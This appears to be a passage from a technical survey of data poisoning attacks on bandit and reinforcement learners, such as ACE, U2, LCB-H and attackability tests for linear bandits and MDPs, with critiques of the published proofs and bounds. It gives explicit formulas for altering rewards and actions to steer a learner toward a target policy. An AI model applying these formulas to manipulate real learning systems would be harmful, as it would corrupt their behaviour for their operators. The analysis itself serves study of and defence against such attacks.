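Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack on bandit learners called ACE (for "adaptive attack by constant estimation"). Whenever the learner pulls an arm i other than the target K, the attacker subtracts

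max( average of i − average of K + β(Nᵢ) + β(N_K), 0 ).

The averages are of the true rewards, and β is the confidence width that Jun and colleagues used. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker therefore always subtracts more than the true gap. ACE does not depend on the learner's algorithm, whereas Jun and colleagues designed a separate attack for each learner. The attacker needs to know only σ.

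For the two arms with means 0.7 and 0.5, with σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and averages that happen to equal the means, the attacker subtracts 0.82 when the learner has pulled each arm once. After 10 pulls of the first arm and 10,000 of the target, she subtracts 0.34. An attacker who knew the means would need to subtract only a little more than 0.2.

Liu and Shroff state that if the learner's regret is O(log T) with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the learner pulls the target T − o(T) times, and the total change is

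O( Σᵢ (Δᵢ + 4β(1)) log T ),

where Δᵢ is the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, Δ is 0.2 and 4β(1) is 1.25. The bound charges every pull at the confidence width after a single observation, so it gives the attacker no credit for learning.

The proof is incomplete because it reuses the argument for the constant attack. Under ACE, the attack amount changes from pull to pull and its excess over the true gap shrinks towards zero, so there is no fixed margin ε that the learner loses with every departure.

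After N pulls, the other arm's altered average is roughly 2β(N) below the target's mean, or 2σ√(2 log(132N²)/N) in the example, while UCB's bonus for the arm is 3σ√(log t / N). Both shrink as 1/√N, so extra pulls do little to make the gap exceed the bonus. UCB avoids the arm only once log(132N²) reaches about 9/8 of log t, so N has to grow roughly as T^(9/16). That is still sublinear, so the attack succeeds by the usual criterion, but the attack cost isn't logarithmic. The attacker can restore the logarithmic rate against UCB by subtracting an extra fixed amount ε each time the learner departs from the target.

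The simulations fit this account. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, ACE changed the rewards by slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy, and by much more than their attack on UCB. Against ε-greedy, even a tiny lead in average reward is enough for the attack to work, so a shrinking margin does little harm.

### U2: making the learners explore

In an MDP, the attacker also has to know the transition probabilities. They affect the target policy's values Q and V and the visit frequency μ(s), and the white-box change χ(s, a) depends on all three. In Rakhsha and colleagues' U2 attack on a sequence of L learners, the attacker uses the first learners to explore the environment and then attacks the rest.

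During the exploration phase, the attacker replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. All policies then earn the same on average, but a competent learner still has to explore before settling on one, because it has no advance information that the rewards are uninformative.

To make this precise, suppose that in any MDP the learner finds a policy within κ of the best after T steps, except with probability q. Pick a state s and an action a, and let g be the smallest fraction of time that any policy taking a in s spends in s. The proof compares the coin-flip environment with two variants:

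- In the first, action a in state s pays 1 with probability 1/2 + κ/g. Every policy within κ of the best then takes a in s.
- In the second, it pays 1 with probability 1/2 − κ/g, and no policy within κ of the best takes a in s.

A learner that has rarely tried a in s sees much the same data in all three environments. Whatever policy it settles on, it would be wrong in one of the variants more often than its guarantee allows. The learner must therefore have tried the action often enough to detect a bias of κ/g in a coin, which takes on the order of (g/κ)² flips. The exact lemma is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, each learner takes a in s at least

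(g/κ)² × 0.02 ℓ² / (log(8/δ) + 1.34 ℓ)

times, where ℓ = log(δ/4q). It requires 4q ≤ δ and κ/g below about 0.35.

A good learner helps the attacker here too, since a κ ten times smaller guarantees a hundred times as many visits. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the lemma is also useful outside security, because it shows that any no-regret learner can serve as a general-purpose explorer, collecting data about an environment before anyone has decided how to use it.

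### When to stop exploring

After each learner finishes, the attacker forms a confidence set, which contains every MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are consistent with her data. She could then attack with the white-box formula, taking the worst value in the set for each term:

χ̂(s, a) = max{ 0, Q_high(s, a) − V_low(s) + ε/μ_low(s) }.

Across all MDPs in the set, Q_high is the largest value of Q, and V_low and μ_low are the smallest values of V and μ. If the true environment is in the set, these changes make the target policy optimal by a margin of at least ε.

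The attacker stops exploring when she can be sure that χ̂ exceeds χ by at most m for every state and action, where m is an excess she has chosen in advance. From then on she applies χ̂ to every learner. If k₀ is an upper limit on the number of exploring learners, then with probability at least 1 − 4p the average cost per step is at most

(k₀/L) × ( R_max + σ√(2 log(2k₀T/p)) + 1 + λ ) + (largest χ + λ + m) × SubOpt(T, ε, p/L) / T,

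where R_max is the largest mean reward in absolute value. The first term is the cost of exploration. The second is the white-box bound, with m added to the largest change.

The errors in Q_high and V_low shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair, so N has to grow as 1/m². When the mean rewards span a range of 1, one of the conditions that guarantee the attacker can stop is

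N ≥ [ (8u + 16γw) / ((1 − γ)² m) ]²,

where u and w are the confidence widths for a reward and for a set of transition probabilities after one observation.

These numbers are very large. One example has 20 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, σ = 1, ε = 0.01, p = 0.05 and a million learners. The lemma guarantees about 15,000 observations of each pair per learner if every policy visits every state 5% of the time, the most favourable case with 20 states, and each learner finds a policy within 0.0001 of the best, except with probability one in a million.

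| Tolerated excess m | Observations needed per pair | Limit on exploring learners, k₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 million | 20,500 |
| 1 | 307 million | 82,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 billion | 328,000 |
| 0.1 | 31 billion | 8.2 million |

In the last row, exploration could use up all million learners before the attack begins. Rarely visited states increase the number of observations required, because the attacker has to estimate ε/μ, and a small error in a small μ changes this ratio a lot. If a policy might visit some state only 1% of the time, the number required at m = 1 rises to 11 billion, and k₀ rises to 76 million. Real learners would probably supply data much faster, since the lemma counts only the visits they must make to be accurate.

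The table also suggests that an attacker shouldn't try to match the white-box cost closely. If learners depart from the target on 2% of steps, reducing m from 1 to 0.5 lowers the cost by at most 0.01 per step for the learners under attack. But it also raises the limit on exploring learners from 8% to 33% of the total, and the attacker overwrites an exploring learner's reward on every step. A large m adds little to the attack cost when departures are rare, although it pushes the altered rewards further outside their normal range, which weakens the learner's regret bound.

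U2 does satisfy the other condition for that bound. The attacker changes her rule only between learners, so each learner faces a single fixed MDP throughout its run, and the proof needs no assumption about dynamic regret. An attacker with only one learner would have to switch from exploration to attack partway through the run, so that learner would not face a fixed MDP.

The attacker could avoid exploration if she already had data, for example from watching other learners on the same platform. Rakhsha and colleagues prove a bound for this case that contains only the second term, with m replaced by an error that shrinks as 1/√N. But learners with ordinary rewards soon stop taking actions that look bad, so N may be small for exactly the pairs the attacker needs to know about.

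### LCB-H: looking for the worst action

Liu and Lai's LCB-H attack targets a single learner and changes only its actions. It approximates their white-box α-portion attack, but the attacker has to learn the worst action, the one with the lowest Q†.

Whenever the learner picks an off-target action, the LCB-H attacker replaces it with the target action with probability 1 − 1/H. With probability 1/H, she instead replaces it with the off-target action whose Q† has the lowest lower confidence bound. An action's bound can be low because its estimated value is low or because she has rarely tried it. She therefore tests neglected actions first and gradually settles on the worst, much as a UCB learner explores and settles on the best.

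To estimate Q†(s, a) at step h, she needs to know how much reward follows when the target policy controls the rest of the episode. But the rest of the episode may include replacements that the target policy would not have made. She corrects for this by importance sampling, which gives each recorded episode a weight according to how likely it would have been under the target policy. Each later step contributes a factor:

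- 1 if the learner chose the target action itself;
- H/(H − 1) if the learner departed and the attacker substituted the target action, because she does so only with probability 1 − 1/H;
- 0 if she substituted a different action.

The product of these factors, multiplied by the reward in the rest of the episode, has the right expected value.

The choice of 1/H prevents large weights, which would make this estimate very noisy. There are at most H − 1 later steps, so the weight is at most (1 − 1/H)^−(H−1), which never exceeds e ≈ 2.72. For H = 10 the maximum is 2.58. If the attacker used the worst action half the time instead, the maximum would be 2⁹ = 512, and a confidence interval based on it would need roughly 40,000 times as many observations to be equally narrow. If she used it every time, as in the best white-box attack, she might never see the target action in some states. At a rate much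 lower than 1/H, the weights would stay small but she would punish departures too rarely.

With probability at least 1 − p, every estimate of Q† based on N observations is within

(e(H − h) + 1) √( 2 log(2SAT/p) / N )

of the truth. If the learner's dynamic regret is at most R(T), Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4p,

cost ≤ loss ≤ (H/Δmin) [ R(T) + 2H² √(log(1/p) R(T)) ] + 307 S A H⁴ log(2SAT/p) / Δmin²,

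where T counts steps and Δmin is again the smallest harm that the worst action does at any state and step. The first term is the white-box bound with α = 1/H, and the second is the price of ignorance.

The form of the second term follows from the width of the intervals. To recognise that one action is worse than another by Δmin, the attacker has to shrink an interval with width of order H/√N to below Δmin, which takes on the order of H²/Δmin² observations. She may need that many for each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step. She also tests an off-target action on only one departure in H, which adds another factor of H. The product is SAH⁴/Δmin², ignoring the logarithm. Δmin has the same role here as m in U2.

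### A bound larger than the number of steps

Liu and Lai tested LCB-H in the same simulation as their white-box attack, with 10 states, 5 actions and H = 10. The states form a ring, and the actions move the learner up to two places in either direction or leave it in place. Each action works as intended with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise the learner lands at random on one of the five nearest states. Each mean reward is 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8.

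Over a billion episodes, LCB-H performed nearly as well as the white-box attack against the same three learners, and its cost and loss also grew as log T.

The theorem does not explain this success. With p = 0.05 and T = 10 billion steps, the second term alone is

307 × 10 × 5 × 10⁴ × log(2 × 10¹³) / Δmin² ≈ 4.7 billion / Δmin².

On the last step of an episode only the immediate reward counts, so Δmin cannot exceed 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the bound is at least 13.1 billion departures. The run has only 10 billion steps, so the bound would hold even if the attack failed completely. The true Δmin is probably 0.15 or less, because it is the minimum over all states and steps and the rewards are spaced 0.15 apart. That would raise the bound to at least 209 billion.

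A vacuous bound with the right growth rate is still useful because it rules out a hidden term proportional to T, so the attack must eventually succeed if the learner's dynamic regret is sublinear. We can also use the formula to estimate when that will happen. The next table shows the second term as a share of all steps in the same environment.

| Steps T | Δmin = 0.6 | Δmin = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
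| 10 billion | 131% | 2,089% |
| 100 billion | 14% | 225% |
| 1 trillion | 1.5% | 24% |
| 10 trillion | 0.16% | 2.6% |

The bound guarantees that LCB-H works within some trillions of steps, and the simulation shows that it can work much sooner. Because the bound is only an upper limit on the attacker's cost, a defender can't treat its large size as protection. The bound also doesn't show how the true cost depends on H or Δmin. Doubling H multiplies the second term by 16, but the true cost may grow more slowly. Liu and Lai suggest that sharper confidence intervals that account for the data's variance could improve the bound.

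They also ran LCB-H on a four-by-four grid with obstacles and again found logarithmic growth. The theorem doesn't apply to this grid as they describe it, because every action in the final cell earns 1 and returns the learner to the start. No action there is worse than the target's, so Δmin is zero.

### Replacing the assumption about dynamic regret

Under LCB-H, the learner's environment changes whenever the attacker changes her estimate of which action is worst, which is why the assumption about dynamic regret is needed. She revises her estimate of an off-target action only after using it as a replacement. The environment therefore changes at most C times, where C is the attack cost, and stays almost stationary when C is small.

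However, this argument is circular, and the general theorems on dynamic regret do not fix the problem. The best rate they give is B^(1/3) T^(2/3) for a variation budget B. If B is proportional to C, the cost bound becomes C ≤ constant × C^(1/3) T^(2/3), which gives only C ≤ constant × T.

Liu and Lai avoid the assumption for one learner, UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each entry of its table. They track the error in that table directly. The error at step h is at most a weighted average of past errors at step h + 1, plus terms for random noise and for the attacker's own mistakes about the worst action. Working back from the end of the episode, they obtain a cost of

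O( H⁵ log(2H/p) + SAH⁴/Δmin + H¹⁰ SA log(2SAT/p) / Δmin² ).

This bound is logarithmic in T and does not depend on an unproved property of the learner, but it includes a factor of H¹⁰. With a leading constant of one, the last term is at least 42 trillion in the simulation, more than 4,000 times the length of the run. If UCB-H's dynamic regret were as low as its ordinary regret in a fixed environment, the general theorem would give a factor of H⁷ instead. Liu and Lai attribute the difference to the changing environment.

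### Skipping the transition probabilities

Rangi and colleagues designed a reward attack on a single learner in which the attacker never estimates where actions lead. The attack needs unbounded rewards, because in their bounded setting changing rewards alone can fail even for a white-box attacker. The attacker knows the noise level σ and a number M such that every mean reward lies between −M and M.

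She estimates the mean reward of each state-action pair, with an upper confidence bound (UCB) and a lower one (LCB). When the learner takes an off-target action in state s at step h, she discards the true reward and records

LCB(s, π†(s)) − ε − (H − h) × (highest UCB − lowest LCB),

where the highest and lowest bounds are over all states and actions. The last term covers the worst possible ignorance about transitions. Even if the off-target action led to the highest reward on every remaining step and the target action to the lowest, the target action would still come out ahead by ε.

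For a learner with regret Õ(Hᵃ√T) over T episodes, where a ≥ 1, Rangi and colleagues state that the attacker changes Õ(Hᵃ√T/ε) rewards, by a total of

Õ( H^(a+1) √T (ε + √log(HTSA)) / ε ).

Compared with their white-box attack, ignorance costs only a factor of order √(log T).

But the individual changes are large. Suppose mean rewards range from 0 to 1, the target action's mean is 0.5, H = 10 and ε = 0.1. An attacker who knew every mean reward but no transition probabilities would record a reward of −8.6 for an off-target action on the first step. With 20 states, 5 actions, 100,000 episodes and σ = 0.5, the confidence width after one observation is 4.4. If the learner has tried the best and worst pairs only once each, the attacker records about −87, compared with about −16.5 after 100 observations of each.

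The attacker may never get those observations. The attack discourages off-target actions from the start, so the learner may try some state-action pairs once and not return, and the formula uses the widest intervals anywhere in the environment. The theorem's bound accounts for this by using the initial width for every change. U2 explores first and then makes moderate changes, whereas this attacker explores very little and must keep making large changes whenever the learner departs from the target.

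Rangi and colleagues compare their attack cost with U2's total of Õ(T log L + L√T). Repeating their attack on L learners would give a total of Õ(L√T), without the term linear in T. In the earlier example with a thousand learners, the total would fall from 7.9 million to 1 million. They attribute the reduction to the fact that their attack doesn't estimate transitions.

The figure of 1 million leaves out the factor H^(a+1), which is at least 100 when H = 10. The paper calls the two settings "not comparable", since U2 needs a long sequence of learners. But U2 doesn't need to know M, and its changes stay within m of the smallest that give the target its margin, so an attacker who faces many learners and must avoid implausible rewards has good reason to prefer it.

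### Regret "in the absence of attack"

Rangi and colleagues' theorem assumes a regret bound that holds without an attack. The proof applies that bound to the altered rewards to limit how often the learner takes off-target actions. But unlike under U2, the recorded reward for an off-target action changes whenever the attacker's estimates change, and those estimates depend on everything the learner has done. A regret bound for fixed MDPs does not cover such rewards.

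The target policy is the best one in every episode, as in the alternating attack on two arms, so the proof would hold for a learner whose guarantee covers arbitrarily varying rewards. The usual bounds for UCB-type learners don't cover such rewards. Rescaling a learner to accept recorded rewards of −87 would also increase its regret by a similar factor.

There is a simple repair, because the attacker knows M. She can skip estimation entirely and record

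−M − ε − 2(H − h)M

for every off-target action at step h. This is low enough whatever the true rewards and transitions are, so the target is optimal by at least ε. It also depends only on the step, so the learner faces a fixed episodic MDP and the regret bound applies once someone has adjusted it for the wider range. With M = 1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the lowest recorded reward is −19.1. The range of mean rewards grows from 2 to about 20, which multiplies the limit on departures by about ten but leaves the √T rate intact.

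This is the constant attack on bandits applied to MDPs, and it requires no samples. Estimation helps only if M is much larger than the true rewards, or if the learner visits every state-action pair often enough for the confidence intervals to narrow.

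## Environments in which no cheap attack exists

In a tabular MDP, an attacker who can set any reward, however low, can make any target policy look best by sufficiently lowering the rewards for actions that depart from it. This may not be possible if rewards must stay within a fixed range, or if the learner uses the rewards of one action to estimate the value of another, so that lowering one action's rewards also affects the others.

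### A reward the attacker cannot lower

Rangi and colleagues show how limiting the range of rewards can defeat the attacker. Their example has two states, two actions and two steps per episode, and all rewards, altered or not, must lie between 0 and 1.

| State | Action | Next state | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Stay | First | 0.25 |
| First | Switch | Second | 1 |
| Second | Stay | Second | 0.6 |
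| Second | Switch | First | 1 |

The target policy is to stay in both states, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from the first state. Switching and then staying earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Rangi and colleagues let the attacker alter only the rewards of non-target actions, so she can lower the 1 to 0 but cannot change the 0.6, which is the reward for staying in the second state. Switching therefore still earns at least 0.6, more than the target policy's 0.5, and she cannot make the target policy look best.

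Replacing actions doesn't help the attacker either. If she replaces the switch with a stay, the learner earns 0.25 and can earn another 0.25 on the second step, which ties with the target. If she leaves the switch unchanged, the learner earns 1.6.

The rule against altering target actions keeps the attack cost down, as in bandits. The attacker would have to add more than 100,000 in reward over a million episodes that start in the first state to close the 0.1 gap by raising the reward for staying there.

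However, the rule is stricter than the attack cost requires. If every episode starts in the first state, the target policy never visits the second, so the attacker could lower the 0.6 as well and would alter rewards only after the learner had deviated from the target policy. The example therefore rules out a cheap attack only if the target policy visits the second state, for instance because half the episodes start there. Lowering the 0.6 only after a switch would then fail, because the learner would average a few altered rewards with many unaltered ones.

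The example also depends entirely on the reward range. If the attacker could record a reward of −0.2 for switching, the route would have a value of 0.4, which is less than the target's value.

### Changing rewards and actions together

An attacker that can change both actions and rewards can always succeed, provided the target's own rewards are positive. Rangi and colleagues prove this with the single-learner version of Liu and Lai's mixed attack, which replaces every off-target action with the target action and records a reward of 0. In the example, a learner that tries to switch now earns 0 and stays where it is. It can then earn 0.25 on the second step, compared with 0.5 for the target.

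Each departure costs the learner exactly the mean reward of the target action it passed up. If the learner's regret is Õ(H^α √T) for some constant α ≥ 1, the number of replaced actions, the number of altered rewards and the total change in rewards are each

Õ( H^α √T / min μ(s, π†(s)) ),

where the minimum is over all states and steps. Rangi and colleagues also argue that no attack of lower order than √T works against every such learner.

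With a regret bound of 2,000 and a smallest target reward of 0.25, the learner departs from the target actions at most 8,000 times. The total change in rewards has a tighter bound. On each departure, the attacker erases the reward of the target action, and the learner loses the same amount, so the expected total erased equals the learner's expected regret. This total is at most 2,000 even if some target action earns only 0.001, although the bound on departures would then be two million.

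However, the attacker must control the learner's actions, and with that control she can run the target policy from the first episode. She changes the rewards so that she rarely has to intervene.

### Arms that share features

The second kind of resistance doesn't depend on the range of rewards. In a linear bandit, each arm has a known feature vector x and a mean reward x·θ. The vector θ is unknown and the same for all arms, so a learner that pulls one arm learns something about the others.

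Suppose θ = (0.8, 0.6) and the target's features are (0.5, 0), so its mean reward is 0.4. To keep the target's rewards unchanged, the attacker must choose a false vector θ† whose first coordinate is also 0.8. A rival arm at (1, 0) then still earns 0.8, and the attacker cannot lower it. The mean reward of a rival at (0, 1) depends only on the second coordinate, so the attacker can lower it from 0.6 to −0.6, which puts the target ahead by 1.

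Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, turned this observation into a general test. The attacker looks for the θ† that gives the target the largest lead ε over every rival while leaving the target's mean reward unchanged and keeping the length of θ† at most 1. They prove that if the largest lead, ε*, is positive, an attack of sublinear cost succeeds against every no-regret learner. They also claim the converse.

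The paper's example has three arms, with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and θ = (1, 1). The mean rewards are 1, 3 and 1, and the first arm is the target. The attacker may choose any θ† = (α, 1), which keeps the target's reward at 1 and gives the other two arms 2 + α and 2 − α. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is always 2 or more, and the target can't be optimal. Without the third arm, the attacker could set α = −2 and succeed. The third arm therefore prevents the attack, even though its true mean reward is no higher than the target's.

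Ignoring the length limit, a simple geometric test can rule out an attack. Suppose some weighted average of the rivals' feature vectors is c times the target's vector. Then, for any θ† the attacker picks, the same weighted average of the rivals' mean rewards is c times the target's mean reward m, so at least one rival has a mean reward of at least cm. The attack is impossible if cm exceeds m for some such average. In the example, the midpoint of the two rivals' vectors is (0, 2), so c = 2.

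By this test, feature vectors of equal length offer little protection. If all the vectors have length 1, the attacker can choose θ† = m times the target's vector. The target's reward is still m, and each rival's reward is m times the cosine of its angle to the target, which is less than m whenever m is positive. Wang and colleagues simulated environments with 30 arms and 10 features, using vectors of length 1. They redrew each environment until it was attackable by the test, so they didn't try the attacks in environments where their theory predicts failure.

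According to Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) characterised attackability for combinatorial bandits, in which the learner picks a set of arms each round.

### What "not attackable" means

The definition of an attackable environment covers every no-regret learner, so an environment is not attackable if even one such learner resists all cheap attacks. Wang and colleagues' resistant learner is LinUCB, a version of UCB that estimates θ by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Their argument is by contradiction:

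1. Suppose a cheap attack makes LinUCB pull the target on all but o(T) rounds.
2. The target's honest rewards then outweigh the attacker's changes, so LinUCB learns the target's true mean.
3. The target's bonus shrinks to almost nothing. The rivals' bonuses shrink more slowly, because LinUCB seldom pulls them.
4. LinUCB pulls the target only when its estimate plus bonus is the highest. The estimated θ must then put the target ahead of every rival while giving it its true mean, which is impossible if ε* is negative.

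This resistance depends on both the environment and the learner's assumption that all arms share one θ, although Wang and colleagues, and later Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, describe it as intrinsic to the environment. Ordinary UCB, which keeps a separate average for each arm, is also a no-regret learner on the same three arms, but Jun and colleagues' oracle attack steers it to the target with a total change to the rewards of order log T. A defender is protected only by running a learner that pools data across arms, as LinUCB does.

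The protection also applies to only one target at a time. In the three-arm example, the arm at (−1, 2) has a mean of 1, so it is just as bad as the first. If the attacker targets it, θ† = (−1.2, −0.1) leaves its mean at 1 and gives the other arms means of −0.1 and −1.4. An attacker who only wants the learner to lose 2 per round can therefore target this arm instead.

The converse fails when ε* = 0. Suppose the target arm has the single feature 1, the rival has 0.5, and θ = 0. Both arms then have mean reward zero, so ε* = 0. An attacker who knows T can add δ = T^(−1/4) to the target's mean and half as much to the rival's. The learner then faces an ordinary linear bandit in which the target's mean is higher by δ/2. With a regret bound of 2√T, it picks the rival at most 4T^(3/4) times, and the attack cost is at most T^(3/4), so both are sublinear. This attack changes the target's reward on nearly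 every round, but by an amount that shrinks as T grows, much as in Ma and Zhou's attack on adversarial bandits. It can't overcome a fixed deficit, so the result for negative ε* still holds.

The length limit also makes one of the paper's corollaries conflict with its main theorem. In the corollary, Wang and colleagues state that ordinary bandits, whose arms have perpendicular features, are always attackable because the attacker can lower each rival as far as necessary. But with five such arms and a target mean of −0.5, a θ† of length 1 can lower all four rivals to −0.433 at best, which is still above the target. By the main theorem, this environment is not attackable. The impossibility result holds where no θ† of any length would work, as with the three arms. Where only the length limit rules out an attack, an attacker who records more extreme rewards may still succeed.

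### Testing for attackability without knowing θ

The test uses θ only through the target's mean reward, so a black-box attacker only has to estimate that mean. Wang and colleagues' attacker first uses rewards from an invented environment in which the target is clearly best, so the learner keeps pulling the target and the attacker sees its true rewards. She then runs the test with her estimate and continues only if the lead is positive. With few observations, she may wrongly judge an environment to be attackable or unattackable.

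When the attacker begins the real attack, the learner's records still contain false rewards for the target arm, and the attacker cancels them with a single large negative reward. If the attacker reported 0.9 on each of 1,000 pulls of an arm whose true mean is 0.4, that reward is about −500. With a first phase of √T rounds, the total attack cost against LinUCB is Õ(T^(3/4)). The jump in rewards would be easy to notice, and Wang and colleagues leave learners that look for such changes to future work.

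### The test for linear MDPs

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended the test to linear MDPs. The attacker chooses a false reward vector θ†ₕ for each step h and maximises ε subject to three conditions:

1. Q†ₕ(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†ₕ(s, a) + ε for every action a other than the target's;
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s))·θₕ;
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d.

The first two apply to every state s that the target policy has a positive chance of visiting at step h. Q†ₕ(s, a) is the value, under the false rewards, of taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards.

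The first condition requires the target action to beat every alternative by ε, counting later rewards. The second leaves the target's own rewards unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target. The third limits the size of the false rewards. The attacker can't change the transitions, so Q† is linear in the θ† vectors and standard software can solve the problem. With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the first condition adds at most 800 inequalities and the second at most 200 equations.

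Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that the MDP is attackable if and only if the maximum, ε*, is positive. With one step per episode, the test reduces to the one for linear bandits. By replacing the third condition with a cap on each change, they recover the threshold Δ₃ for Q-learning.

They also give ε* = −0.1 for Rangi and colleagues' two-state example. This is correct if altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and some episodes start in each state. But the third condition as written only requires the length of θ† to be at most 2 in this example. The attacker could then record a reward of about −1.75 for switching out of the first state, which would raise ε* to about 1.65, so the choice of limit can change whether the example counts as attackable.

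The test can also cover an attacker who would accept any of several similar target policies. If these policies all visit the same states, the solver finds the easiest one. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately.

### Why a positive margin should be enough

If ε* is positive, the attacker records φ(s, a)·θ†ₕ whenever the learner departs from the target or is in a state the target never visits. Each departure is supposed to add at least ε* to the learner's regret, so there are at most R(T)/ε* departures, and the third condition limits the attack cost of each.

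There is a gap in this argument, because Q† assumes that a learner which departs once will follow the target policy from then on. A counterexample needs only three states and ten steps:

- In the rich state, staying earns 1 per step. In the poor state, it earns 0.1. Half the episodes start in each.
- The target policy is to stay in every state.
- From the poor state, the other action leads to a third state, the bridge, which the target policy never visits. From the bridge, the other action leads to the rich state.

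The test compares staying in the poor state, which is worth 1 over ten steps, with moving to the bridge and staying there. The attacker can make staying on the bridge worth nothing, so ε* is positive. A real learner would go on from the bridge to the rich state and earn 8 in the remaining eight steps. The attacker can't lower that sum without changing rewards often, because the target policy earns the same rewards in half the episodes. The third condition lets her lower each of the two rewards before the rich state to about −2.2, but the route is still worth about 3.5. The test therefore gives the wrong answer here if the attacker has to respect the test's own limit on rewards.

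If the test compared the target with the best possible continuation after each departure, it would avoid this error and the problem would stay convex. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues avoid the error in their black-box theorem by assuming that no action leads out of the set of states they consider.

### Why a negative margin blocks the attack

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q by regression on the features and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attack of cost o(T) makes LSVI-UCB follow the target in all but o(T) episodes. The learner then visits every state and action on the target's path a number of times proportional to T. Working back from the last step, they show that the attacker's average change along that path tends to zero, so the estimates there converge to the true values. Whenever the learner chooses the target action,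 that action's estimated value must be at least as high as any other's, up to a vanishing error. From these estimates they construct false reward vectors that satisfy the second condition with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε*.

They treat ε* = 0 separately and conclude that the environment is not attackable in that case, but they consider only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged. The two-armed example with θ = 0 is a one-step linear MDP, and the attack that succeeds on it changes the target's rewards.

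The proof that LSVI-UCB resists attack uses a modified version of the algorithm, although the abstract calls it standard. LSVI-UCB normally has a fixed regularisation weight of 1, which pulls its estimates slightly towards zero. In the proof, the weight grows with the episode number t as 4HS√(dt), and the regret bound rises from order √T to T^(3/4). With 20 states (S), 10 features (d) and 10 steps per episode (H), the weight is about 358,000 after 20,000 episodes. The learner has only 20,000 observations for each step at that point, so its estimates are close to zero whatever the data. The observations don't outweigh the regularisation until about 6.4 million episodes.

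The larger weight is meant to keep the estimated vectors shorter than 1/(2S), or 0.025 with 20 states, so that the constructed reward vectors satisfy the third condition. It can't do this in general, because the same proof has the estimates converge to the true values along the target's path, and a true reward of 1 on the last step requires a vector of length at least 1. As with linear bandits, the impossibility result is therefore established only where no false rewards, however large, would succeed.

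### A conditional result for black-box attackers

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call their black-box guarantees primarily empirical, but they do prove a conditional bound. The attack has two phases, like Wang and colleagues'. The attacker first steers the learner to the target policy to observe its true rewards, then computes a fixed penalty for departures. If both phases succeed, the cost is

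Õ( d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S T^(3/4) ).

The theorem assumes sufficiently varied data, a positive margin in both phases, and a particular type of learner that models its environment. It also assumes, without proof, that the learner's regret stays low after the switch between phases, which is the hardest assumption to justify for a learner whose rewards have just changed.

With the same 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps, and a leading constant of one, the bound is about 336 million at T = 20,000. Each reward must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can change the rewards by at most 10 per episode, or 200,000 in total. The bound falls below the maximum possible change only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ episodes.

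If either phase fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable". As Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues point out, this means only that their construction failed with the available data, so a different attack might work.

### Experiments on learned features

Few real tasks come with features that make them linear, so anyone applying the test has to estimate the features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measured how much errors matter by adding noise to the reward vectors of synthetic linear MDPs and checking whether the sign of ε* stayed the same. They used three groups of 100 MDPs, each MDP with 20 states, 5 actions, 10 features and 10 steps.

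| Noise level | ε* above 0.1 | ε* between −0.1 and 0.1 | ε* below −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 60% | 100% |

Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but noise in the features often did, even at low levels. This matters because the remaining experiments all rely on learned features.

These experiments used four standard tasks. In Half-Cheetah a simulated robot learns to run, in MountainCar a car must climb a hill, in Pendulum the learner balances a pole, and in FrozenLake it crosses a grid to reach a gift. The attacker wanted the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the opposite hill, the pole to stay at 90 degrees, and the FrozenLake learner to miss the gift. The representation came from CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately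 linear.

CTRL produces different features on each run. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues reran it, stopping early and adjusting its settings by hand, until they had 100 representations classified by the test as attackable and 100 classified as resistant. They then ran their white-box attack on each for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows the share of cases where the outcome matched the prediction.

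| Task | Predicted attackable: cost slowed | Predicted attackable: target behaviour appeared | Predicted resistant: cost did not slow | Predicted resistant: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions are clearly informative. Even so, the attacker achieved the target behaviour in 7% to 12% of the supposedly resistant cases.

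The cost test is weak evidence that an attack's total cost grows sublinearly. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the total cost over the first 500 steps and checked whether the later total stayed below it. An attack whose cost fell from 1 per step to 0.5 and stayed there would pass, although its total cost would still grow linearly. The measure of the learner's behaviour is more direct, except in FrozenLake, where the attack would count as successful if the learner failed to reach the gift for any reason.

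The attack's failures in resistant cases are also to be expected, because it takes its false rewards from the solution of the test, and those rewards don't make the target look best when ε* is negative. These failures don't show that every other attack would fail. The resistance theorem doesn't show it either, because it covers learners with growing regularisation, and the experiments used the original LSVI-UCB and a related learner built on CTRL, both without it.

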